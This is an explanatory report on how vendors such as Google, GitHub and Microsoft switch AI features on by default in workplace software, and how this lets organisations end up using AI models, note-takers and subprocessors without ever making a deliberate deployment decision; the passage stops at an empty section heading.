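# AI features switched on by default, and the loss of the organisation's decision to deploy

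## What an organisation decides when it deploys AI

Software companies increasingly add AI features to products that organisations already use, such as email, video meetings and word processors, and switch them on for every customer who does not object. On 10 November 2026 Google began doing this for business customers of Gmail, with summaries of long email threads and a tool that drafts messages. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) reports that both features are on by default and that each employee may turn them off. Within about two weeks, AI could be summarising the correspondence of a company that had never discussed whether it should.

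An organisation that buys a separate AI product has to choose it, pay for it and set it up. In doing so it makes a *deployment decision*, meaning that it deliberately decides to put an AI capability into use. Reviews, contracts and some legal duties depend on that decision. An organisation may never make it when AI is added to software it already has. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, warns that employees may already be using such features whether or not anyone made a procurement decision or analysed the risk. A workshop of the British trade body techUK, in a report carried by Wired-Gov, likewise found that vendors regularly activate AI inside products already under contract, sometimes without the buyer knowing.

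### Release and deployment

In AI policy, "deployment" refers to two different acts. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, the company that built a model deploys it by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Under the EU's AI Act, the customer is the *deployer*, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. Yesiltuna (2026) suggests that the EU's legislators chose the unusual word "deployer" because "user" and related words already had other meanings in European product law.

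A clearer word for the first act is *release*, meaning a developer's or vendor's decision to make a model or feature available to customers. "Deployment" can then keep its European sense. Release and deployment require different knowledge. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them at or before release, but the developer cannot know that a particular customer holds its disciplinary hearings by video.

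### From the developer to the user

Suppose a surveying practice of 200 people wants software to write up its meetings. Several parties make choices before any employee receives a summary. A developer trains a language model and releases it. A *vendor*, the company that supplies the software with AI built in, turns the model into a meeting summariser. The vendor may also be the developer, as Google is with its Gemini models. If not, the developer may become a *subprocessor*, another company that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf, under the vendor's contract. The firm's *administrator*, who controls its settings in the vendor's software, then chooses for the firm, and each employee chooses among the options those settings allow.

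Of these people, only the administrator acts for the organisation, and employees may be able to override the administrator's choice. Google Meet, Google's video-meeting service, has an AI note-taker called "Take notes for me". An administrator can make it start automatically, but employees can switch that off for meetings they host, according to a February notice (Google, 2026). Gmail's AI settings work in a similar way, but the administrator can also leave the choice to employees. According to Alamo, if the administrator doesn't select the relevant options, the company has no default of its own and employees decide for themselves. An *unconfigured setting* is one on which no administrator has made an explicit choice. It still has an effect, because the software has to behave in some way.

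### Software that changes after purchase

When firms bought software in versions, they kept version 5 until somebody paid for version 6 and installed it. The upgrade was an occasion to ask what was new. Cloud software runs on the vendor's computers, where each customer has a *tenant*, a separate account and settings within a shared service. The vendor changes the program for all tenants, usually in stages. Google, for example, commonly says in its notices that a feature may take up to 15 days to reach everyone. Customers benefit from getting security fixes automatically, but they get new features the same way.

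Google's note-taker shows how much a product can change in a year. In October 2025 a host could request notes for a single meeting from the calendar. In January 2026 Google added a switch, off by default, that started notes in every meeting a person hosted. From March it turned automatic notes on for organisations in an early-access programme. In July it announced an option to start notes only in meetings of three or more people, on by default for Business Standard and Business Plus customers and off for Enterprise customers. In August it began letting the notes include screenshots of what people presented. The July change took effect for Business customers from 29 September, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026). A firm that reviewed the note-taker in January would have approved a product that wrote notes when a host wanted them, but by mid-October the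 same product could be taking notes and screenshots in meetings where no one had asked for either.

A customer's own review can become outdated in the same way. Robert Kirk, who runs an analytics company, told TechTarget about a large broker-dealer whose staff spent months deciding the exact words and phrases that an email-monitoring system should flag. The broker-dealer then added a language-processing platform that used word association and picked up more than what was on the list.

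### Opt-in, opt-out and active choice

A *default* is the state a setting takes when nobody chooses. A feature that is *on by default*, or opt-out, runs unless someone turns it off, while one that is *off by default*, or opt-in, runs only if someone turns it on. An *active choice* design has no default, so the person must pick an option before going on.

The design of the choice can differ between administrators and users. In May 2026 Google gave administrators a setting that requires meeting participants to actively agree before anyone records them or takes AI notes, according to a notice that Devicebase reposted. The setting gives participants an active choice, but it is opt-in for the administrator because it is off by default.

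An opt-in design leaves the decision to the customer, though it cannot make anyone think hard about it. The surveying firm's administrator might turn the feature on in ten seconds because a colleague asked. Brian Fending, a security consultant quoted in TechTarget's *How to decide which AI features are worth turning on*, thinks this is common. He says most enterprises let the people in charge of individual products change such settings without ever settling who has the authority. Still, someone at the firm has to turn an opt-in feature on. With an opt-out design, the firm can end up using AI because nobody did anything, and people tend to leave defaults alone.

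### What "on" can mean

For years, the technology chiefs of US states asked vendors whether a product contained AI and whether they could turn it off. Officials on a panel covered in StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) said that question may now be moot because so much of what vendors sell contains AI. The question was also imprecise, because "on" can mean at least four things.

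A feature may be *installed*, meaning that its code is part of the software the firm runs but nobody can use it yet. It may be *available to users*, meaning that employees see a button and can press it. When Google (2025) let hosts request notes from the calendar, it described the feature to administrators as available by default and to users as off by default. Both descriptions were accurate, because hosts had the option but no meeting got notes through it until a host chose them.

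A feature may also be *processing data unasked*, as the note-taker does when it starts by itself in a meeting of three. It then processes the words of people who never saw the setting, including the surveying firm's clients. Finally, a feature may be *able to take actions*, such as sending email, booking appointments or changing records. Fending advises going slowly with these features, because they could do damage anywhere the employee's account can reach, however narrow the task the vendor intended.

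Vendors' notices use the word "on" for all of this. Digital Matters' list of Google's September defaults shows the automatic note-taker as "on", along with an image-making app that runs only when someone opens it and connectors that let Gemini draw on customer, accounting and project records in seven other business products. Connectors are an awkward case because they let the AI read more without necessarily letting it change anything.

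### What the decision brings with it

Suppose the surveying firm buys its summariser as a separate product. The head of operations proposes it and becomes its owner, the person who answers for it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires Australian government bodies to name an owner for every AI use that falls within the agency's policy, and to record the use in a register with its business objective, risk rating and date of last assessment.

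The owner has to say what the summariser is for. A purpose such as "minutes of client meetings" excludes disciplinary hearings. Someone then checks security and privacy, including where the audio goes, how long the vendor keeps transcripts, and who receives the notes. In January 2026 Google set its note-taker to share notes by default with all invited guests inside the organisation, and let hosts change this unless an administrator forbade it. The setting matters a good deal for a meeting about one employee's pay.

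Part of the safeguard is that assessment and approval come before deployment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* has agencies begin their assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply any agreed protections before deployment. In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) calls for privacy officials to be involved before an agency invites bids, and for an official to authorise the system before it runs. It also calls for agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable. Agencies' contracts must bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent. Agencies should also consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features.

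A private firm of 200 people would do less than this, and there are doubts about how good such reviews ever were. But it could still sign a contract that limits what the vendor does with recordings, and run a trial in which 15 people use the summariser for six weeks and check whether it gets names and measurements right. Before everyone else gets access, staff would learn to read a summary before sending it and to tell clients that software is taking notes.

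The firm can say no throughout this process. If the trial goes badly, it does nothing further and the summariser is never deployed. NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, makes this decision an explicit step, in which the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST adds that the decision should weigh costs and benefits in context and draw on a broad set of interested parties.

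### The same summariser, as an update

The firm might instead get an identical summariser without looking for one, because the vendor of the video-meeting service it has used for years adds the feature and switches it on by default. The original purchase settled other matters. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* uses the purchase of a video-conferencing suite as its example and lists considerations including the number of simultaneous users, call quality and compatibility with existing software. The firm may have examined all of those carefully.

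| Step | When the summariser arrives in an update | Can it still happen afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Nobody takes it on | Yes |
| Stated purpose | The vendor's rule applies, such as every scheduled meeting of three or more | Yes, though staff will have formed habits |
| Security and privacy review | The summariser processes meetings before anyone checks it | For future meetings only |
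| Contract | The terms for the video service apply | At renewal, or if the vendor agrees |
| Trial | All 200 people get it within weeks | Only if the firm first switches it off for most of them |
| Staff training | Staff find the feature for themselves | Yes, after the first uses |
| Chance to refuse | Doing nothing means yes | No; the firm can only withdraw it |

When an AI feature is switched on by default, the organisation permanently loses the chance to take the steps that had to come before deployment. A review in November can stop the summariser from processing a pay discussion in December, but it has already processed the October discussion, and the notes may be in six inboxes. Rejecting the tool now means taking it away from colleagues who have started to rely on it, and can mean losing other features too. Alamo found that Google offers no separate switch for Gmail's thread summaries,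 so an employee who wants to remove them must turn off "smart features", which also disables the drafting tool and possibly the sorting of mail into tabs.

Customers sometimes get time to decide before a feature is switched on. Google announced the Meet change on 16 July and promised that nobody's meetings would change before 21 September, which gave administrators at least nine weeks to switch it off. In that time, an attentive administrator at the surveying firm could have called a meeting, run a trial and reached a real decision. But nothing in the process required this, and a firm that size would more likely be on a Business plan, where the notes are on by default, than on an Enterprise plan. The notes are off by default on Enterprise plans, whose customers are the most likely to employ someone to review such changes.

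Marks & Clerk, a law firm, suggests ways for customers to regain the chance to decide whether to deploy AI features, though it concedes that there is no perfect solution. Customers can treat a vendor's release notes as the trigger for a review, make one person responsible for monitoring them, and keep a fast procedure for disabling a feature. They can also set AI features to start off in the vendor's console, if it allows this, and ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give advance notice and leave AI features off by default. A customer without the bargaining power to get such a contract can at least record that it has accepted the risk.

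Even the official procedures have a gap. The American memo excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. It would plainly cover a summariser that an agency bought as a separate product, but might not cover one added to a widely sold video service. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, the Australian policy also excludes incidental AI in off-the-shelf software, unless the AI is designed to use personal or sensitive data, as a meeting summariser could well be. Australian agencies should also watch for changes that their vendors make, but someone at the agency still has to notice the update.

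## How an untouched setting came to mean "on": GitHub Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs a service on which programmers store and review code. It also sells Copilot, an AI coding assistant that lets programmers choose among language models from several developers, including Anthropic and Google. Companies buy one of two plans, Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise, and their administrators control which models and features staff may use.

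In November 2025, GitHub treated one of these controls as off if a company's top administrators had never touched it. From late August 2026, it treated an untouched control as on for most models, and in September it announced the same rule for features. A company could move from the old rule to the new one without doing anything.

### From the enterprise to its organisations

A large GitHub customer has an *enterprise* account that contains smaller accounts called *organisations*. An insurer might have one organisation for the programmers who work on claims and another for those who work on pricing. Owners administer each organisation. GitHub calls a setting that controls a model or feature a *policy*.

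According to GitHub's documentation, the enterprise's administrators choose first. If they enable or disable a feature, their choice applies to both claims and pricing. For most policies they can also select "Let organizations decide", which leaves the choice to each organisation's owners. Some programmers get their Copilot licence directly from the enterprise, so they have no organisation to decide for them. For these programmers, a further setting determines whether "Let organizations decide" turns the feature on or off.

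The administrators can also leave the policy unconfigured by doing nothing, as can an organisation's owners once the choice is theirs. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* defines "unconfigured" for models at both levels. At the enterprise level, a model is unconfigured if the administrators have not added it to their list of models. At the organisation level, it is unconfigured if the enterprise has made it optional and the owners have neither enabled nor disabled it. Every new model starts out unconfigured.

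If nobody at the insurer has chosen whether to allow a new model, GitHub's rule for unconfigured settings determines whether a programmer in pricing sees it in the model menu. GitHub can change that rule for all its customers at once.

### When unconfigured meant off

Until November 2025, if the insurer's enterprise administrators had never set the policy for a feature, the owners of the pricing organisation could sometimes enable it anyway. GitHub described this as a fault and fixed it. After the fix, a feature whose policy was unconfigured at the enterprise level was disabled in the organisation, and the owners could not change that. GitHub said it aimed to keep features restricted until an enterprise administrator explicitly enabled them or delegated the choice.

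GitHub made an exception for organisations that had already enabled a feature in this way, letting them keep it to avoid interrupting their work. But if an organisation switched the feature off, it could not switch it on again until the enterprise changed its policy.

The same wish to avoid disruption could also be a reason to leave a feature on. On 3 November, GitHub (2025) gave administrators a policy to control agent mode, in which Copilot carries out a coding task in several steps inside the programmer's editor. All users already had agent mode, so GitHub enabled the new policy by default. Administrators could now turn the feature off, but their programmers might already have been using it for months.

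### The new default for models

GitHub first removed a step for individuals. Until February 2026, people on its personal plans might have had to visit a settings page before they could use a new model. GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026) announced that new models would be available immediately, to reduce friction and ambiguity. Individuals lost little, since the person who would have changed the setting was also the one who would use the model. In a company, the programmer who uses the model is seldom the person responsible for where the company's code goes.

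On 27 July, GitHub (2026) gave the Copilot app its own policy, enabled everywhere by default. Customers had asked to control the app separately from the version of Copilot that programmers run by typing commands. GitHub also said that programmers using the app are still subject to their company's usual reviews, because they submit their changes as pull requests, which are proposals that colleagues can inspect before the code joins the main program. This is reassuring about the quality of the code but less so about privacy, because the AI has already read the code it was working on by the time a colleague inspects a pull request.

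Two days later, GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced a single policy for all generally available models, meaning finished models as opposed to previews. The policy was itself enabled by default. From 26 August, these rules would apply:

- If an administrator has explicitly enabled or disabled a model, GitHub leaves that choice alone.
- A model on which nobody has made an explicit choice "inherits default". It follows the policy live, so changing the policy changes all such models immediately.
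- An administrator can disable the policy for the whole enterprise, or only in organisations with stricter requirements.
- Models in preview stay outside the policy, as do open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3.
- Models that GitHub's data-retention agreement does not cover also stay outside it. The example in July was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and GitHub later added Fable 5.1.
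- If an enterprise has restricted Copilot to models that keep data in a particular region, or that comply with the US government's FedRAMP security programme, the policy does not turn on models that break the restriction.

GitHub's main reason for the change was that administrators would no longer have to turn on each new model by hand, so staff would get the latest ones sooner. It described the opt-out as a control for customers that "need stricter governance". Every business customer had previously approved models one at a time, but GitHub now presented this as a special requirement that some might have.

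Administrators had 28 days' notice, during which they could set the policy without affecting anyone's access. The period took up most of August, when many offices are short of staff. Enforcement then began at different times for different enterprises, up to 1 September, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026). GitHub also changed the label on models for which nobody had chosen a setting from "inherits default" to "Delegate to default policy", which wrongly suggests that somebody delegated the choice.

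### One enterprise before and after

Suppose the insurer's enterprise administrators had enabled some models, disabled others and never touched the rest. In the table below, "on" means programmers can select the model in Copilot.

| Model | Administrators' explicit choice | Before 26 August | After, with the policy left alone | After, with the policy disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enabled | On | On | On |
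| B | Disabled | Off | Off | Off |
| C | None | Off | On | Off |
| D, open-weight | None | Off | Off | Off |
| E, outside the data-retention agreement | None | Off | Off | Off |
| F, in preview until October | None | Off | Off, then on when it becomes generally available | Off |
| G, new in October | None | Not yet in Copilot | On as soon as it is generally available | Off |

The administrators may have missed model C, or they may have read about it in June, disliked its developer's terms and decided to leave it off. Until August, they could carry out that decision by doing nothing, since the model was already off. But GitHub's settings recorded the decision in the same way as an oversight, so the promise to preserve explicit choices did not cover it. To keep model C off, the administrators had to go back and disable it by name, or disable the policy.

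A company that knew about the change and objected to it could easily disable the policy. By changing one setting, the insurer could get the results in the last column, which match the situation before 26 August for every model that already existed. It would lose nothing else, unlike an employee who turns off Gmail's thread summaries.

Disabling models one at a time gives less protection. Administrators could not disable model G individually in August because it was not yet on the list. GitHub recommends that administrators check its changelog for new models and choose a setting for each. But with the policy enabled, programmers can use a new model before the administrator has chosen its setting.

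Whether an untouched setting means "on" can depend on GitHub's own labels, as with Model F. The setting keeps a model off while it is in preview and turns it on the day GitHub declares it generally available, even though the insurer has done nothing and the model may have barely changed.

An explicit refusal can also fail to reach a particular person. A programmer may have Copilot through both claims and pricing. When two organisations in one enterprise have set a policy differently, GitHub usually applies the less restrictive setting, though it notes some exceptions. Suppose the enterprise leaves a model to its organisations and the owners of claims disable it. Before August, the programmer would normally have got the model only if somebody in pricing had enabled it. Now it may be enough that nobody in pricing has touched the setting. (If the licences come from two separate enterprises,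 GitHub almost always applies the more restrictive setting.)

### From models to features

On 24 September GitHub announced that it would extend the approach to features from 22 October, again giving 28 days' notice. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes a setting called "Default policy for new features" with three options. "Enabled" makes current and future features available unless an administrator has decided otherwise. "Disabled" keeps unconfigured features off and requires an administrator to approve each future one. "Let organizations decide" leaves the choice to each organisation. GitHub set the policy to "Enabled" from the start, and its documentation warned that unconfigured features would turn on if administrators took no action.

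As with models, GitHub promised to keep explicit choices and to leave previews off unless somebody opted in. When a preview feature becomes generally available, any choice an administrator has already made about it carries over, so a feature that was refused stays off. But if the insurer enables a preview so that a few people can test it, the feature stays enabled after the preview ends unless someone switches it off.

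GitHub put a banner in the settings showing how many eligible policies were still unconfigured, but administrators had to go through the pages to find out which ones were about to change. Digital Matters recommends using the banner as an inventory, since neither GitHub's announcement nor its documentation listed every feature the change would affect.

The two affected policies identified by name cover code review, in which Copilot comments on proposed changes, and MCP servers, which connect Copilot to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* describes the MCP policy as the one with the greatest reach, and advises companies never to leave it to a default. Convective sells help with such settings, so it has an interest in saying this, but the MCP policy does differ in reach. A new model changes which AI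 reads the insurer's code, whereas an MCP server might let Copilot read the insurer's customer records. Enabling the policy does not connect anything by itself, because somebody still has to choose a server, but it may let a programmer make the connection before anyone responsible for the records has considered it.

Delegating the choice does not guarantee that anyone will make it. Convective points out that if an enterprise selects "Let organizations decide", any setting an organisation hasn't configured follows the default. It therefore recommends sending every owner the decision and the date. Otherwise the insurer's administrators might believe they had asked the pricing team to decide when the team's owners didn't know they had a decision to make.

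Even an explicit choice lasts only as long as the policy it was made under. On 28 August, GitHub (2026) said it would combine three products under one policy: Copilot's chat on the website, its chat in the phone app, and its cloud agent, which works on coding tasks by itself on remote computers. A company that wanted the chat without the agent would no longer have a separate policy for each. In the same notice, GitHub changed the default effort level for code review to "Balanced". GitHub could still change how Copilot reviewed code after an administrator had enabled code review.

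### One standing choice

Before August, a new model reached the insurer's programmers in four steps. Its developer released it, GitHub added it to Copilot, an administrator turned it on, and a programmer selected it. With the default policy enabled, the administrator no longer has to turn on each model. If GitHub adds ten models in a year, the insurer makes one decision about all ten, or none if it never opened the setting.

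A company could have good reasons to choose this policy. Businesses often approve a supplier once without inspecting every delivery. Ten approvals a year can easily become a formality, and a slow administrator can keep programmers on an older, weaker model for weeks. A manager who understands this and deliberately enables the policy has made a deployment decision, although a very broad one. But programmers get the same models on the same terms at a company whose manager has never seen the policy and so has made no such decision.

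The broad decision also depends heavily on GitHub's judgement. The exclusions show that GitHub considers whether a model is finished, whether it is open-weight and whether the data-retention agreement covers it. These criteria do not show whether the model makes mistakes in the insurer's old pricing code, or whether it tends to exceed its instructions as an agent. The insurer could find that out with a short trial on its own code, but nothing prompts it to run one when the model is on by default.

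A company might trust one developer's models and have doubts about another's. By mid-October, according to Digital Matters, the policy had turned on models from two developers, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for customers that had never changed it. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* reports that Microsoft plans a similar default for Claude in its own office software from 9 December.

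In November, GitHub (2026) announced two new models in the same weekly notice. Claude Fable 5.2 requires data retention, so its policy was off by default and business administrators had to turn it on. GitHub listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as available to business customers, and a company that had left the default policy alone apparently got it without any decision by an administrator. GitHub can evidently require a separate decision for a particular model when it thinks one is necessary, as it did here because of data retention. Fable 5.2 was also among the most capable models in the world at the time, but under GitHub's rules, capability is not a reason to require a separate decision.

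Programmers may not have to choose a new model either. On the personal plans, people can turn on an "Auto" mode, in which GitHub picks the model for them. If a company's programmers use the same mode, GitHub could start using a newly released model on the company's code without an administrator or programmer selecting it.

Because untouched models follow the policy's current setting, one person can also switch many models on or off at once. Suppose the insurer disables the policy in August and leaves 12 new models unconfigured over the following year. If a colleague then enables the policy to get one of them, all the eligible ones turn on. GitHub warns that settings can drift when too many people can change them, and advises companies to review who has access and monitor the log of changes. In an emergency, a company can disable the policy to remove every untouched model immediately.

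When enforcement began in August, GitHub said it was considering making the overall policy an explicit decision and removing the "Delegate to default policy" state, so that settings would reflect intentional choices rather than inferred ones. The effect would depend largely on what happened to new models before administrators decided, which GitHub left open. A company that turned the policy on would still receive the next model without anyone there having looked at it.

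## How installation and contracts stopped needing a decision: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Before an organisation can use a new AI product, someone usually has to install it and someone has to accept the terms of the company that will handle the data. Both steps give people a chance to ask whether the organisation wants the product. Microsoft has removed these steps for many customers of Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the suite's AI assistant, is a separate product from GitHub Copilot and has its own settings.

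Suppose an accountancy firm in Leeds has 300 staff and has used Microsoft 365 since 2019. It bought Copilot licences for 40 of them, and nobody has opened the Copilot settings since.

### How the updater installs the app

The Microsoft 365 Copilot app is a Windows program that puts Copilot's search, chat and agents in one place. An employee can download it, or an IT department can send it to every computer with the tools it uses for other software. Microsoft can now also install it through the updater for the desktop versions of Word and Excel, without the employee or the IT department doing anything.

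According to Microsoft's documentation, a computer needs Version 2511 or later of the Microsoft 365 desktop apps before the Copilot app installs in the background. Microsoft released that version in December 2025 to customers who take new features as soon as they are ready, and in January 2026 to those who take them monthly. The app can then take up to seven days to arrive, and it appears in the Start menu. Computers on the half-yearly update schedule don't get it, so a firm that prefers less frequent updates may avoid the app regardless of its view of AI.

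The updater installs the app for everyone who uses the computer. If one partner at the Leeds firm had installed it on a shared PC for her own account only, the trainees who log in to that PC would now have it too. The updater does this only once, so it won't reinstall the app if someone removes it.

Blocking the Microsoft Store to stop staff adding programs doesn't keep the Copilot app out, because the app comes through the Office updater and not through the Store or Windows Update, as Gadget Review's *Microsoft Is Force-Installing Its Copilot App on Windows 11… Again* explains. Switching off the Office features that send documents' content away for analysis doesn't prevent the installation either, according to Windows Latest (2026).

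To prevent the installation, an administrator has to clear a checkbox that covers the whole tenant. It is in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, under Customization, Device Configuration and then Modern Apps settings. Microsoft warns people not to confuse this site with the Microsoft 365 admin center, which has the other Copilot settings. In some companies, different teams run the two sites. When an administrator asked about the installation in an online discussion, Microsoft replied that people whose admin centers belong to a separate team would need to work with that team.

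Collab365's *Microsoft will auto-install Copilot app on business PCs again from June* notes that Copilot's paid features still require a licence after the app is installed. But 260 people at the Leeds firm who have no licence would see a Copilot icon that nobody at the firm had chosen to give them. According to Collab365's *Microsoft resumes default Copilot app installs on business PCs*, the people who run such projects could previously assume that the app would stay off many computers until somebody decided to roll it out, and they could use that time to set rules about data and about checking Copilot's work.

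### Nine months of changing dates

Microsoft (2025) announced the installations on 12 September 2025 in the Message Center, where it tells administrators about coming changes. The installations were due to start in early October, but on 19 November Microsoft moved the start to early December. It told administrators where to opt out and suggested that they warn staff and the helpdesk about a new icon.

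On 16 March 2026, Microsoft announced that it had temporarily disabled the installations. Computers that already had the app kept it. The notice gave no reason, though Microsoft's documentation attributed the suspension to an unspecified "technical issue". Others suspected that customers had forced the change. Windows Latest's *Microsoft says it won't auto-install Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows 11* (2026) attributed it to probable outrage. Neowin's *Microsoft hits pause on forced Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout* suggested that complaints sometimes work, but acknowledged that Microsoft had not given a reason. By June, Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* also gave a technical issue as the cause.

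Microsoft's explanation fits the later events better. The company resumed the installations within three months with the same default and the same opt-out, which it probably would have changed if an outcry about the default had caused the pause. Complaints might still have affected how long the pause lasted.

Microsoft announced the resumption on 2 June in its next version of the notice, which gave 4 June as the start of the first of several stages. On 15 June, it changed the timetable again, to run from mid-June to mid-July. An administrator who read about the suspension in March could reasonably have put the matter aside, and would then have had two days between the new announcement and the first stage. The June notice also no longer gave the location of the opt-out. Microsoft advised administrators to inform users "before deploying", although its own updater now handled deployment. It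 also wrote that it had identified no compliance considerations.

Microsoft excluded customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, from automatic installation from the start. It applies the exclusion based on the location of the customer's tenant, regardless of where the computer is. In its example, an American company's laptop in France can receive the app automatically, while a French company's laptop in the United States cannot. The Leeds firm gets the app because the UK is outside the EEA.

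### When Claude came with its own contract

Copilot originally ran on models from OpenAI. On 24 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) offered Anthropic's Claude as an alternative in Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, and in Copilot Studio, where customers build their own agents. Claude was off until an administrator opted in.

Opting in meant accepting Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement. Anthropic ran the models outside Microsoft's environment, so Microsoft's main contracts with the customer, the Product Terms and the Data Protection Addendum, did not cover them. Those contracts set out Microsoft's commitments on handling customers' data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) quotes a longer list of what customers gave up when they used Claude, including Microsoft's promises about audits, service levels and copyright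 claims. The writer thought Microsoft had rushed the launch.

Microsoft calls a company in Anthropic's position an independent processor. Such a company has its own contract with the customer, and Microsoft's services don't use its AI unless an administrator enables it. An administrator could accept the terms without reading them, but a customer with a lawyer had a new document to send her, and she might well have asked why the customer's files were going to a business it had no other dealings with.

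### The same models as part of Microsoft's service

Microsoft announced in *Coming Soon*, a notice of 8 December 2025, that Anthropic would be a subprocessor under Microsoft's contract from 7 January 2026. Claude would be on by default for most commercial customers, but off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Government customers could not use it.

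This removed the contractual step for customers, because Microsoft made the agreement with Anthropic itself. The customer's contract with Microsoft already provides for subprocessors, which Microsoft assesses for security and privacy before adding them to a public list. Customers can subscribe to notifications when the list changes. A company in Chicago that had never considered Claude therefore had nothing to sign in January, and its lawyer would hear about Anthropic only if she or a colleague followed the list or the Message Center.

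In exchange, customers got much better terms. Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum now applied to Claude, as did the Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against certain copyright claims over the AI's output. Anthropic could use the data only to provide the service. *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, by the Spanish IT company Everywan, describes the change as an improvement because customers now have one agreement to read instead of two, and says they will notice the benefit when they need to make a claim.

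The better terms also made the default possible. Microsoft could hardly have accepted Anthropic's contract on behalf of thousands of companies. Once it had brought Anthropic under its own contract, it could switch Claude on for all of them and say, with some justification, that it was extending a service they had already bought.

Berry (2026), an analyst at the independent firm Directions on Microsoft, warned in *Data Risks* that under the new terms data still went to Anthropic's servers, mostly in the United States, in data centres run by Amazon and Google. Some companies have rules against this, regardless of whose contract applies. Berry wrote in January that a customer could disable Claude and lose only a few agents that create Office files.

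Within five months, refusing Anthropic's models meant giving up more features. The June update of Berry's *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (2026) lists two that run only on Claude: Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across Outlook, Teams and other programs, and the AI in SharePoint, where many companies keep their documents. Neither works in a tenant that has disabled Anthropic. Berry still advised customers with unanswered questions to disable Anthropic until they had answers.

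A company's earlier refusal also might not last. Suppose the Chicago company had studied Anthropic's terms in October 2025, disliked them and left Claude off. Microsoft's notice made no exception for the company and retired the setting in which it had left Claude off. To refuse again, the company had to find the new setting and change it. European companies that had already opted in, by contrast, had to do so again. Office 365 for IT Pros called this reasonable, since they would be using Claude under different terms. The terms had changed just as much in Chicago, but Microsoft did not ask companies there to opt in.

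Until spring, administrators also had to make a single decision about Claude for everyone. Microsoft planned to let them restrict it to chosen people or groups from late April, which would make it practical to try it with 15 employees first.

### A separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint

Claude was off by default for European customers, probably because it was outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process their data within the EU and EFTA. The boundary goes further than the law requires, and it has never covered the UK.

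Within months, the protection from that default had a gap. In April 2026, Microsoft added another setting, "Copilot in M365 apps with Anthropic models", for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK. In *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft told administrators that the setting was on for their tenant, subject to Anthropic's capacity, and would take effect on 4 May unless they changed it. It applied first to Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer.

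Microsoft disclosed that Claude would process the content outside the EU Data Boundary. It said it would store no customer data there and would encrypt everything in transit. For example, a spreadsheet of a client's salaries would stay in a European data centre, but a computer outside the boundary would process its contents whenever somebody asked Copilot about it.

Microsoft's other statements are hard to reconcile with this notice. On 30 April, four days before the change, Microsoft (2026) announced Claude for editing Word documents and said it would be off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. Microsoft's documentation gives another rule, under which the new setting is on by default for tenants newer than 25 March 2026, and it tells older customers to check the Message Center for their default. The same documentation warns that Claude and related features are unavailable unless the customer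 has enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor, which, taken literally, would make the separate setting redundant.

Everywan noticed the same problem in August. It thought the general setting appeared to govern the one for the apps, but it declined to conclude that European documents were already leaving the boundary. Later descriptions suggest otherwise. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), published in November, lists "All users for Microsoft 365 apps only" as an option within the general setting, so a customer could apparently have Claude on in Excel and PowerPoint and off everywhere else.

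A firm that received the notice about 4 May and did nothing probably had Claude reading its spreadsheets from that date. Microsoft has not published which older tenants were in this position, so the Leeds firm, with its 2019 tenant, would have to find an old notice or check its settings page. Even the page could be misleading, because the setting for the apps is greyed out if an administrator has since turned Claude on more widely.

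Everywan gives the example of two companies in the same street, with the same plan and the same number of staff. If one set up its tenant in February and the other in April, they may have different defaults for where their documents go.

### An "off" that lasted 15 days

In July, Microsoft applied the subprocessor arrangement to OpenAI. Copilot had used OpenAI's models for years, but Microsoft ran them on its own computers and OpenAI never handled the data. *OpenAI as a Copilot Subprocessor* (Jain, 2026) explains that OpenAI could now run some of the models itself, under Microsoft's contract. Staff would see the same Copilot as before.

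Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) notified administrators on 9 July that the new setting was disabled but would turn on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers unless they had selected "No users". An administrator who saw it disabled on 10 July might have assumed that she didn't need to do anything, but she still had to select "No users" to keep it disabled.

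Jain found a second notice that described the same feature as opt-in. She thinks Microsoft sent the two notices to different groups of customers, and recommends that each company look up the one it received. Which notice the Leeds accountants received could matter to their clients because, according to Jain, the models OpenAI runs itself lack several attestations. The missing attestations include a SOC 1 Type 2 report, in which an auditor examines controls relevant to clients' financial reporting.

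### The European default changes

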